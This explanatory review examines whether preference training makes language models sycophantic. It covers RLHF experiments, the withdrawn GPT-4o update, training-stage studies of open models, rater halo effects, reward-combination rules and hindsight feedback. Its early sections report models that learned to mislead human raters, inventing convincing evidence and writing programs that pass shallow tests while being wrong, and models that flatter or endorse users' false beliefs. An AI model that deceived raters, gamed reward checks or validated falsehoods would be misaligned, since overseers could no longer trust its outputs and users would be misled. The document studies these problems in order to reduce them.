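Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied a different risk, that training against an imperfect reward might make a model's errors harder for people to catch. Their prompts contained no user belief to flatter, and they paid people to try to catch the errors.

In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and another from general preferences in Chatbot Arena. In the second task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. There weren't enough human judgements of programs to train a reward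 model, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because their raters mostly ran a few simple tests. The rule agreed with the raters almost as well as they agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63).

The 35 raters for the first task were native English speakers from the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could see the passage and had three minutes per question. The 10 raters for the second task were students of computer science or electronic engineering who knew Python. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. All raters earned more for correct verdicts, and none knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training. Each comparison used 250 questions.

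These verdicts count as rater-confirmed correctness, not just approval. An answer key or a full set of tests supplied the ground truth.

| | Passage questions, general reward | Passage questions, task-specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of answers raters judged correct | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate, before → after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
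| False positive rate, before → after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely changed in any of the three. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters judged correct, rose by 18 to 24 points. With the task-specific reward, raters ended up wrong more than half the time.

Raters were as careful with the trained model as with the original. They used the full three minutes on passage questions for both models, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, against 540). The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more believable. In one case it made up economic statistics, and the rater cited them as the reason for agreeing. Its wrong programs were more tangled, and more of them passed the few tests that raters wrote. One passed every test its rater tried but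 only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but that model's programs typically failed the rater's first test.

Wen and colleagues also trained a model with ground truth as the reward. Correctness went up, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the damage. The experiment also shows a limit of rewarding only correctness. On the passage questions, the trained model chose better answers but didn't learn to explain them well, and raters often said they were unsure.

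### How far the experiment holds up

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, an article for the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that bugs in the code inflated these results. They explain that the training code cut each passage to its first 482 tokens, which in about 86–88% of cases left too little text to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage. Since the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, the policy could only learn to sound right.

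They repeated the general-reward experiment, one of the three, with a newer policy model. They gave both it and the reward model the whole story, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

This is a serious objection to the passage results. Wen and colleagues replied that they left the information out deliberately, because real raters often can't read a long source. That is true of many rating jobs, but it is much less natural to assume that the policy can't read the source. The passage experiments are best read as a test of what happens when neither the model nor its grader can find out the truth, and they probably exaggerate the effect of ordinary preference training.

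The programming results are more reliable, although the experiment's code also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that experiment with fixes or repeat any of the human ratings. So there is decent evidence that a reward based on a shallow check can teach a model to pass shallow checks, but little evidence about how large the effect is when the model has the information it needs to answer correctly.

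### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-known case from a real product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company rolled it out over April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

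ChatGPT's training combined several reward signals for things such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also says user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that the update "focused too much on short-term feedback".

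The reward gap helps explain how one extra signal could matter so much. When developers average two rewards, they also average the two gaps. Suppose the main reward has a gap of −0.2, so it favours corrections, and the thumbs signal has a gap of +0.5. If the thumbs signal gets 20% of the weight, the combined gap is −0.06 and training reduces agreement with false claims. At 40%, with the main reward itself unchanged, the combined gap is +0.08 and training increases that agreement.

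A thumbs-up is also close to pure approval. Users rate answers to their own messages, usually without any instruction to check the answers. OpenAI still finds the signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

OpenAI's tests before the release failed for a related reason. The company had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but a test that measures approval can't detect when a model has become too good at winning approval. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release check specifically for sycophancy, however, and decided to trust the positive results.

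This case shows that the problem can reach a product with about 500 million weekly users. But the update changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs signal. OpenAI did not publish sycophancy rates for versions with and without that signal, and it described the cause only tentatively.

### Models were sycophantic before preference training

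In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case that preference training is a minor cause. They tested three families of small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. In the first stage, pre-training, a model learns to predict text from the internet and other sources. In the second, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate example answers to instructions. The third is preference training, which for these families was direct preference optimisation (DPO) or a close variant. DPO makes chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones, without using a separate reward model.

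Yang and colleagues ran three tests at each stage. The first measured how often the model switched from a correct answer to a maths or medical question when challenged with a wrong alternative, sometimes backed by a made-up citation. The second measured how often it sided with an opinion the user had stated, where 50% is neutral. The third measured habits such as validating users and accepting their framing when they ask for personal advice.

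| Sycophancy score | Before SFT | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer: SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Gives up a correct answer: OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Gives up a correct answer: Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sides with an opinion: SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Sides with an opinion: OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
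| Sides with an opinion: Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Flatters in advice: SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Flatters in advice: OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Flatters in advice: Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In every row, the model's score after SFT was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, but lowered it in four others and left one unchanged. The average change over all nine was about +0.3 points. On the factual-question test, which is the most relevant to agreeable falsehoods, preference training lowered the score in two of the three model families.

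These measurements of the trained models' behaviour make it hard to argue that most sycophancy comes from preference training, at least in models like these. The largest increase after SFT came from a later stage of OLMo 3's training, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which doesn't use preferences. That stage raised agreement with users' opinions by 11.7 points.

The 92% figure compares total scores, but a model that ignored the user would still score about 50% on the opinion test. Measured from that neutral point, Tülu 3's lean after SFT was 83% of its lean after preference training. Changes can also cancel out in an average. Preference training raised the rate at which OLMo 3 validated people whom an online forum had judged to be in the wrong from 74.0% to 87.6%, while scores on other parts of the advice test moved less or fell.

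Yang and colleagues also measured sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that corresponds to agreeing with the user, then measured how strongly each dataset activated it. The SFT and preference data scored about the same per example in two of the three model families, but training used 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. Within the preference data, the chosen answers scored higher than the rejected ones in all three families. The reward-gap theory requires this kind of difference, but here it didn't reliably make the finished model more sycophantic.

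### Whose preferences were they?

These models mostly learned from other models' preferences, so they are weak evidence that human raters are not at fault, which is what the title *Don't Blame The Preferences* suggests. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers of two of the families built their data. For about half of OLMo 3's pairs, the chosen answer automatically came from a large model (Qwen3-32B) and the rejected one from a tiny model (Qwen3-0.6B). GPT-4.1 judged most of the others. Tülu 3's pairs also relied on a GPT judge. Studying these families can teach us a lot about modern preference training but only a little about human ratings.

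Blank and colleagues also found a larger effect than Yang and colleagues did. They measured sycophancy by taking 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly and having a user object in one of 11 ways, such as telling the model to admit its mistake. OLMo 3 gave up its correct answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after preference training. Tülu 3's rate fell slightly after preference training.

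Almost nothing in OLMo 3's preference data looks like sycophancy. Only 11 of some 260,000 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and in those both answers sensibly accepted the correction. Blank and colleagues traced the increase in sycophancy to the models that wrote the answers. Qwen3-32B, which wrote the chosen answers, was 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones, and OLMo 3 seems to have picked up the difference from pairs on unrelated topics. When they swapped the labels so that the smaller model's answers were chosen, the trained model gave up its correct answer only 0.6% of the time. Across 15 further models trained on answers from different pairs of writers, the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates predicted fairly well how sycophantic the trained model became.

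Preference data could make a model more sycophantic even if a fact-checker confirmed that the chosen answer in every pair was the accurate one. This complicates the idea that such data cause sycophancy by rewarding agreeable falsehoods. Filtering out up to 60,000 of the most suspicious examples had only a weak effect.

### Why the measurements differ

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, offer a good explanation for much of the disagreement. They tested 13 copies of open models from different stages of training and measured how strongly a user's claim influences the model separately from how strongly the model favored its original answer beforehand. A simple count of changed answers combines the two.

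Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 90% and the wrong one 10%. The right answer leads by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If a user's suggestion reduces the lead by 2.5, the model changes its answer. Further training might move the probabilities to 99% and 1%, a lead of about 4.6. A suggestion that then reduces the lead by 4 won't change the answer, even though its effect is larger than before. Counting changed answers would make the model look less sycophantic after the further training.

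Yao and colleagues found that every model deferred to claims in the prompt before any fine-tuning. The models already gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source, as a person without other information might reasonably do. But dropping an answer because the user objects was mostly absent before fine-tuning, and every fine-tuned model did it more than the model it came from, including those trained with SFT but not preference training.

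Deference probably explains the high scores that Yang and colleagues recorded before SFT. Their challenges always named a wrong answer, and half of them put that claim before the question, so a model could score high just by deferring. Blank and colleagues challenged the model only after it had answered, and some of their challenges gave no reason or alternative. This explanation is an inference from the two designs, since nobody has run both tests on the same models with the same questions.

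### How much better ratings could achieve

The open-model results are consistent with the theory. Shapira and colleagues predict that preference training will increase agreement with false claims where the reward gap is positive and reduce it where the gap is negative. They found gaps of both kinds, so one would expect sycophancy to rise in some cases and fall in others, much as it does in the open models. Wen and colleagues measured how well people catch errors, which is a separate question. The open-model results do contradict the common claim that preference training creates most of the sycophancy in a finished model.

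If better ratings only stopped preference training from making models worse, the gain would often be small. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the gain would average 4.2 points in four comparisons and be zero in the other five. Tülu 3 would still have sided with users' opinions 84.8% of the time. The gain would be larger in a case like Blank and colleagues' OLMo 3 result, where it would be 20 of the 32 points. But those ratings came from models and an automatic rule, so better human raters would not have helped directly.

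However, if raters reliably chose corrections over endorsements, training would push sycophancy below its starting level, as the top row of the first table shows. (Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty on agreement that would prevent the rise in sycophancy without new ratings.) The experiment with swapped labels shows that preference training can remove nearly all of one kind of sycophancy. But it did so by training the model to prefer a much weaker model's answers, which would presumably make its own answers much worse. Useful ratings would have to achieve a similar reduction while still rewarding good answers, and they would have to cover enough cases in which the user is wrong.

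Better ratings might also have an effect that these tests can't detect. Much of the SFT data for the open models came from larger commercial models, which had gone through preference training. Some of the sycophancy that Yang and colleagues attribute to SFT may therefore have started with human raters at another company. In a preliminary check, the researchers found that one set of human preferences showed less of the sycophantic pattern than the SFT data did. But they couldn't test the commercial models' own data, because the companies don't publish it.

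## Does scoring accuracy separately from overall liking help?

A separate accuracy score helps if somebody has checked the answer and the score has enough weight in the reward. It doesn't help when raters share the user's misconception, and a simple weighted sum can still favor a likeable answer after raters have noticed an error in it. Researchers have had better results from replacing raters' opinions about accuracy with automatic fact-checking, but they tested this on factual questions, not on users who held a false belief.

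### Rating forms with an accuracy score

According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the largest recent releases of human preference data for models come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. In the first, *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 American annotators scored answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used the same five scores with about 1,000 annotators, at least three of whom rated each answer.

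Each score runs from 0 to 4. Helpfulness is the overall quality rating. For correctness, 4 means everything is accurate and nothing necessary is missing, 2 means a mix of correct and incorrect information, and 0 means everything is wrong. Annotators could also tick boxes, including one for responses that failed to address a false premise in the prompt. They also recorded how confident they were in the correctness score, choosing "unsure" when they couldn't verify key information.

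This is close to what the antibiotic example needs. A rater could give answer A full marks for helpfulness and none for correctness, and tick the box for the uncorrected premise. The confidence rating also helps tell a confirmed verdict from a guess. But the correctness score also covers completeness, so a rater might mark answer B down for not naming an antibiotic, as the user asked. The reward model also learned only the five scores, so neither the confidence rating nor the false-premise box affected the reward.

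Separate scores can also disappear when developers prepare the data. In UltraFeedback, a large public dataset, GPT-4 scored answers on several qualities, including truthfulness. Lambert describes how developers turn such ratings into preference data by pairing the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. The pair shows which answer was rated higher, but not whether truthfulness made the difference.

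A 2023 method by Wu and colleagues, cited by Hosking and colleagues, went further by using detailed criteria and scoring particular spans of text. With answer A, a rater could mark the amoxicillin recommendation as false without marking down any sound advice around it.

### The halo effect

In the first HelpSteer dataset, raters' correctness and helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.85, where 1 would mean that either score predicted the other perfectly. In HelpSteer2, the correlation was 0.94. Squaring these correlations shows that the shared variation rose from 73% to 89%, so either score added little information to the other.

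The extra scores also added little to the reward model. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained one reward model on all five scores and another on helpfulness alone. On RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher, the helpfulness-only model scored 93.0% and the five-score model 92.4%. The five-score model did slightly better on the hardest chat comparisons (85.5% against 84.2%). RewardBench covers chat, safety, maths and code, so these figures don't show how either model would score a pleasing but false answer.

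One possible reason for the overlap is the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences judgements of separate qualities. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to work by Thorndike in 1920. A rater who likes answer A's warmth may rate its accuracy too highly. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) cites the halo effect as the reason raters tend to mistake fluent text for truthful text.

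But a high correlation doesn't prove a halo effect. Accurate answers are more useful, so a careful rater should usually give them higher marks for helpfulness. Wang and colleagues think the correlation rose to 0.94 because, once almost every answer was coherent, helpfulness depended more on accuracy. The scores in HelpSteer2 also varied more, which alone would have raised the correlation from 0.85 to about 0.90 if helpfulness had depended on correctness exactly as it did in the first dataset.

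A rough calculation suggests that raters' errors on the two questions were linked. Different annotators agreed at about 0.79 on each score, where 1 is perfect agreement. If that figure is treated as a correlation, an average of three annotators has a reliability of about 0.92. Two such averages with unrelated errors couldn't have a correlation much above 0.92, but the correlation was 0.94. This doesn't show which score influenced the other. If only one annotator notices a mistake, that person will rightly lower both scores. Agreeable falsehoods may also be so rare in the data that they hardly affect the correlation.

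Better evidence comes from the experiments by Hosking and colleagues described earlier, in which an answer's relevance and tone affected how many factual errors raters marked. Different people gave the overall scores, so assigning the two tasks to separate groups doesn't remove the halo effect. The researchers suggest precise instructions, several examples and trained annotators as a partial remedy.

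AI judges have a similar problem. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) reports that when a language model scored several qualities of a text in one reply, a high score for coherence was followed by much higher scores for consistency, which made the scores less accurate. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, used AI judges to grade student essays and found that scoring each quality in a separate call halved this halo effect. There was no credible evidence that the AI judges showed a stronger halo effect than trained human raters. To limit the effect, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has AI judges assess one criterion at a time in its main comparison.

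### Four ways to combine the scores

Developers who collect two scores have to decide how each score counts toward the reward. Suppose raters score both answers to the cold question on NVIDIA's 0-to-4 scale. Answer A gets 4 for liking, and answer B gets 1 for liking and 4 for accuracy. A's accuracy score might be 0 if raters look up its claim about amoxicillin, 2 if they also give credit for its sound advice about rest, or 4 if they believe antibiotics cure colds.

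**Weighted sum.** Wang and colleagues combined their scores as

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

The weights, 0.65 for helpfulness and 0.8 for accuracy, are the ones that best separated good answers from bad ones in RewardBench. If liking stands in for helpfulness and both answers are equally coherent, the true answer, B, scores 0.65 × 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.85. The false answer, A, scores 0.65 × 4 = 2.6 if its accuracy score is 0, so B wins. If A's accuracy score is 2, its total is 4.2 and it wins. In general, the false answer wins whenever 0.65 times its lead in liking is larger than 0.8 times its deficit in accuracy, which happens here once A's accuracy score goes above about 1.6.

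A **gate** gives an answer its liking score only if its accuracy score reaches a threshold, say 3, and otherwise gives it 0. A high liking score then can't make up for a known error, but liking still decides between accurate answers. However, a small change in the accuracy score can change the reward a lot. If A's accuracy score rises from 2 to 3, its reward jumps from 0 to 4. And if every answer the model writes fails the gate, they all get the same reward, which doesn't help the model distinguish minor errors from dangerous ones.

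A constraint method trains the model to maximise average liking while keeping average accuracy at or above a target. The training program usually does this with a weighted sum of the two scores, increasing the weight on accuracy whenever average accuracy is too low. With a target of 3.8, a model choosing between answers A (accuracy 0) and B (accuracy 4) could give A up to 5% of the time.

A model can meet an average accuracy target even if its errors are concentrated in one kind of question. Suppose 50 questions in 1,000 involve a popular misconception. A model that endorsed all 50 misconceptions but answered the other 950 questions perfectly could still meet the target. Those 50 are also the questions where a false answer would increase liking the most. Developers could set a separate target for questions that contain a false belief.

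With a penalty on agreement, the reward is the liking score minus a fixed amount whenever the answer endorses a false claim by the user. A penalty of 4 reduces A's reward to 0, and B's stays at 1. The rule doesn't penalize agreement with true claims. It also doesn't penalize errors unrelated to the user's beliefs, so it wouldn't replace a general accuracy score.

| Rule | A scores 0 for accuracy | A scores 2 | A scores 4 |
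|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | B wins, 3.85 to 2.6 | A wins, 4.2 to 3.85 | A wins, 5.8 to 3.85 |
| Gate at 3 | B wins, 1 to 0 | B wins, 1 to 0 | A wins, 4 to 1 |
| Constraint, average accuracy of at least 3.8 | A in up to 5% of answers | A in up to 10% of answers | No limit on A |
| Penalty of 4 | B wins, 1 to 0 | B wins, 1 to 0 | A wins, 4 to 1 |

The last row assumes that developers rely on the same raters to learn whether the user's belief is false. Every rule fails in the last column because no formula can recover information the raters never had.

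B is also a hard case because hardly anyone likes it. When A scores 2 for accuracy, a fully accurate answer needs a liking score of only about 1.6 to beat A under the weighted sum. A friendly reply that explains why antibiotics won't help should easily score that high. Much of the benefit of an accuracy score therefore depends on whether the model can write a correction that people don't mind reading.

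### How large should the penalty be?

Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty that stops preference training from increasing agreement with false claims. Let m₁ be the average of exp(β · r) over the starting model's endorsements of a false claim, and m₀ the same average over its corrections. Training multiplies the odds of an endorsement by m₁/m₀. If developers subtract λ from the reward of every endorsement, the odds are also multiplied by exp(−βλ). The two effects cancel when

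λ = max(0, (1/β) · ln(m₁/m₀))

The maximum means that there is no penalty if training would reduce endorsements anyway.

In the earlier example, raters chose the endorsement 55% of the time, and training at β = 5 raised endorsements from 30% to 54%. A penalty of 0.2, equal to the reward gap, would keep them at 30%. The formula also works when the average gap is misleading. In the example with many tactful endorsements and a few crude ones, the average gap was slightly negative, but heavy training still raised endorsements to about 75%. The formula uses the same exponential weights as training, so it gives a penalty of about 0.38 there.

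The penalty lowers the reward for every endorsement of a given claim by the same amount, so it doesn't change how endorsements rank against each other, or how corrections do. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies that endorse the false claim no more often than the starting model, the policy trained with this penalty stays closest to what training would otherwise have produced. Calculating a penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so they also derive a version with one penalty for all prompts that contain a false claim. That version prevents endorsements from becoming more frequent on average, but not necessarily on each prompt.

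The minimal penalty only prevents an increase, so a model that starts by endorsing a false claim 30% of the time still does so afterwards. Developers could choose a larger penalty. In the same example, a penalty of 1 would bring the rate below 1% if developers could reliably detect the endorsements.

That condition is hard to meet because a detector has to identify both when the user's claim is false and when an answer endorses it. Shapira and colleagues point out that users often only imply what they believe, and that neutrality can be hard to tell from soft endorsement. They also warn that training may exploit the detector's errors.

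Suppose the detector misses one endorsement in ten because the wording is subtle. With a penalty of 1 and β = 5, the true endorsement rate would fall from 30% to about 11%, and almost all the remaining endorsements would be subtle ones. A developer using the same detector to measure progress would see a rate of 0.6%. Doubling β to 10 would raise the true rate to about 24%, while the detector would find almost nothing. This is still better than no penalty, but developers need a different detector, or people, to check the result.

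False alarms also matter, because if a detector often mistook tactful corrections for agreement, the penalty would train the model to be blunt. The automated grader described earlier flagged about 14% of answers that humans had judged acceptable.

There is some evidence that the approach works. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) used a linear probe, a simple classifier, to detect signs of sycophancy in a reward model's internal activity. They subtracted the probe's output from the reward, and optimising for the new reward made several open models less sycophantic. According to Shapira and colleagues, this optimisation was best-of-N selection, not further training. They did not test their own penalty, and they think the more important question is whether a penalty can reduce sycophancy without losing the other benefits of preference training.

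A penalty on agreement could also make a model stubborn. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) describes a reward designed to prevent this. One part rewards the model for keeping its position when a user applies pressure, and another rewards it for following the evidence in the prompt. A separate part penalizes hedging and flattery. The model should then change its answer when the evidence changes, but not because the user insists.

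### Rewarding facts that a program has checked

A fact-checking program can score accuracy in place of raters. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers did this in 2023 and 2024. A program such as FActScore splits an answer into claims and has a language model check each one against retrieved documents. The share of claims that the documents support is the answer's factual precision. The researchers then built preference pairs by choosing the answer with higher factual precision, and trained on them with DPO.

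This improved precision, but models tended to give shorter, less detailed answers. A model can reach perfect precision by stating one safe fact, which is much easier than stating fifty without a mistake.

Chen and colleagues wanted to use a fact-checker directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. The one they chose, VeriScore, checks claims with Google Search and took about two minutes per answer. They rebuilt it to take less than five seconds. They had a language model write about 7,000 factual questions. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B first learned to imitate its own most precise answers to about 3,000 of them, then trained on the other 4,000 or so with this reward:

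R = F/(T + 1) + a · log(1 + F) + b · W

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number of those claims that the search results support. The first term rewards precision and the second rewards detail. W is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than the original model's answer to the same question, and 0 otherwise. The weights a and b control the importance of detail and general quality.

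The table gives averages over six sets of factual questions. For the last column, GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with the original model's, so 50% means no change in general quality.

| Training | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Imitating its own most precise answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
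| The same, then DPO on precision | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (a = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and quality (b = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (a = 0.01, b = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

Rewarding precision alone improved precision but made the answers less helpful. Adding a reward for detail made them even less helpful. The model learned to pad its answers with true statements that had little to do with the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, one early version said he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

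Adding the quality term cut the number of unsupported claims per answer from 22.1 in the original model to 10.8, while precision fell by 1.6 points. GPT-4o judged the new answers better overall, but it chose them only 47.1% of the time on one of the six sets, a collection of especially hard questions.

These results describe the trained model's behaviour, but programs did all the measuring. Chen and colleagues did not have people check the answers, which they say would have been too expensive at an estimated $4 per answer. They did use different models to check facts in training and in testing, which makes it less likely that the trained model had just learned the quirks of one fact-checker.

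Their reward is a weighted sum, so an answer with a false claim can still outscore a fully correct one. Suppose two answers to the cold question make ten claims each. All ten are correct in one answer, while the other has nine correct claims about rest, fluids and symptoms, plus the false claim that amoxicillin will shorten the cold. If the judge prefers only the answer with the false claim, that answer scores 9/11 + 0.1, or about 0.918, and the correct one scores 10/11, or about 0.909. Precision counts every claim equally, even though the user asked only about amoxicillin. In an answer with 40 claims, the judge's preference makes up for four false claims.

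The language model that judged quality may well have learned that antibiotics don't cure colds, so this exact case might never arise. The experiment shows that a separate factuality reward makes answers more accurate in general. Whether the reward also makes a model more likely to correct people needs a separate test, because the experiment's prompts were requests for facts, not statements of a user's mistaken belief.

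Recent papers also combine factuality with other rewards. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps a preference reward model to maintain readability and penalizes excessive length. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) rewards a correct final answer and adds the average factuality of the reasoning steps before it, so a model earns less if it reaches the right answer through false statements.

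The evidence for using human accuracy scores as a training reward is weaker. Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with reinforcement learning on their weighted sum, in which correctness had the largest weight. The probability the model gave to the true answers in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, fell from 60.3% to 56.3%. When they instead used DPO on pairs chosen by helpfulness alone, it rose to 63.2%.

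They suspect the fall happened because their training prompts included few multiple-choice questions, the format of this test. The two runs also used different training methods, so the comparison doesn't show that the correctness score did any harm. But it isn't surprising that choosing pairs by helpfulness also favoured true answers, because correctness and helpfulness are so closely correlated.

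### When the criteria themselves reward agreement

Developers often have an AI judge score answers against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. Splitting quality into separate criteria doesn't help if some of them reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with 20 values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They had Claude Opus write two rubrics for each value, one that favoured the value and one that favoured its opposite. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but some rubrics encouraged it. One of the social harmony rubrics rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

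The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, separately on each of the 40 rubrics, using prompts from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's crowdworker data. After 1,000 training steps, they measured how often each model agreed with a claim that called for correction. On average, models agreed 39.88% of the time when the rubric emphasised a value and 36.93% when it suppressed one. A model trained with a neutral judge agreed 37.89% of the time, so emphasising the values raised agreement by about two points and suppressing them lowered it by about one.

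The effect was small, but for all 20 values the model trained on the emphasised rubric agreed inappropriately more often than its counterpart. The largest difference was 5.98 points, for supportiveness. The average difference grew during training, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000, so longer training might have increased it further.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked values from a list of 3,602 because they were likely to produce this result. When they tried 20 values at random, the differences went in both directions. The experiment is good evidence that a well-meant criterion can make a model more sycophantic, but not that most criteria do. They did not pair any of the rubrics with a separate accuracy reward, which might have offset the effect. An easier precaution would be to rewrite the criterion, for instance by defining supportiveness as kindness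 in how an answer corrects the user.

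## Does it help to ask raters after the outcome is known?

Waiting for the outcome helps when the outcome exposes the AI's mistake. In the main experiment on this, a shopping assistant trained on ratings given after the purchase misled customers much less than one trained on ratings given right after the conversation. But a language model supplied both sets of training ratings, and the purchases were simulated. No published study appears to have trained a chat model on real people's delayed ratings and tested whether it endorses fewer false beliefs.

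With hindsight feedback, raters wait to judge an answer until the user has acted on the advice, a predicted event has or hasn't happened, or someone has established whether a claim was true. For example, someone who buys a television because a chatbot said it had 8K resolution can rate the chatbot again once they have the television and can check.

### An early rating is partly a forecast

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that much of an answer's value depends on what happens after the user acts on it. A user who rates the answer immediately has to predict the outcome, and the answer influences that prediction, so a model can earn a better rating by making the user too optimistic. For example, a chatbot's claims about a television can influence a rating given before it arrives, but they can't change the television's resolution.

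They define the user's utility as the total reward from the end of the conversation onwards:

U = Σ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜ is what the user does, and r is how good the result is for that user. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. Let EU(s, z) be the average of this total when the world is in state s and the user leaves the conversation in state of mind z. The two values are then

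foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from b(s | z)

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from P(s | w)

In the first line, b is the user's belief about the world, which depends on z and therefore on the answer. In the second, P is a simulator's estimate of the world given its own information w, and developers can keep the conversation out of w. The user's state of mind still appears inside EU in both lines, because an answer is supposed to affect what the user does.

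Suppose a cheap television has a 10% chance of having 8K resolution. A customer who buys it gets a utility of 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't. A chatbot says that it does, and the customer is now 95% sure. The foresight value, which uses the customer's belief, is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, but the hindsight value, which uses the actual 10% chance, is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. If the chatbot had admitted that it didn't know, the customer would have bought nothing and both values would be 0. Immediate ratings would therefore favour the false answer (0.9 against 0), while the honest answer would be rated higher after delivery (0 against −0.8).

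The rater doesn't have to wait for every consequence. Liang and colleagues prove that if the rater sees N steps, later steps can change the comparison between two models by at most γᴺ⁺¹ times the largest possible difference, where γ is the discount factor. With one step per day and γ = 0.9, that limit is 31% of the largest possible difference after ten days and 4% after thirty. The result assumes that the rater correctly values everything that has happened so far, as an earlier version of *RLHS* (2025) states. This assumption holds for the resolution of a television but often fails for medical advice.

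### Simulated shops, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues tested the idea in an online shop, a restaurant guide and a course-advice service. In each conversation, a user had to choose among three options, each with a price and eight features. Only the chatbot could see the features. The user had one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, and sometimes also wanted the lowest price. Some entries in the chatbot's information were marked "not specified", so it could make up the missing details.

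The language model Llama 3.1 70B played the user. It talked to the chatbots of two competing shops, decided what to buy, if anything, and rated which shop had served it better. With immediate feedback, it compared the shops right after the conversations. With "partial hindsight", it first saw how its choice had turned out, for example whether the television had 8K resolution. With "oracle hindsight", it received all the information about the outcome.

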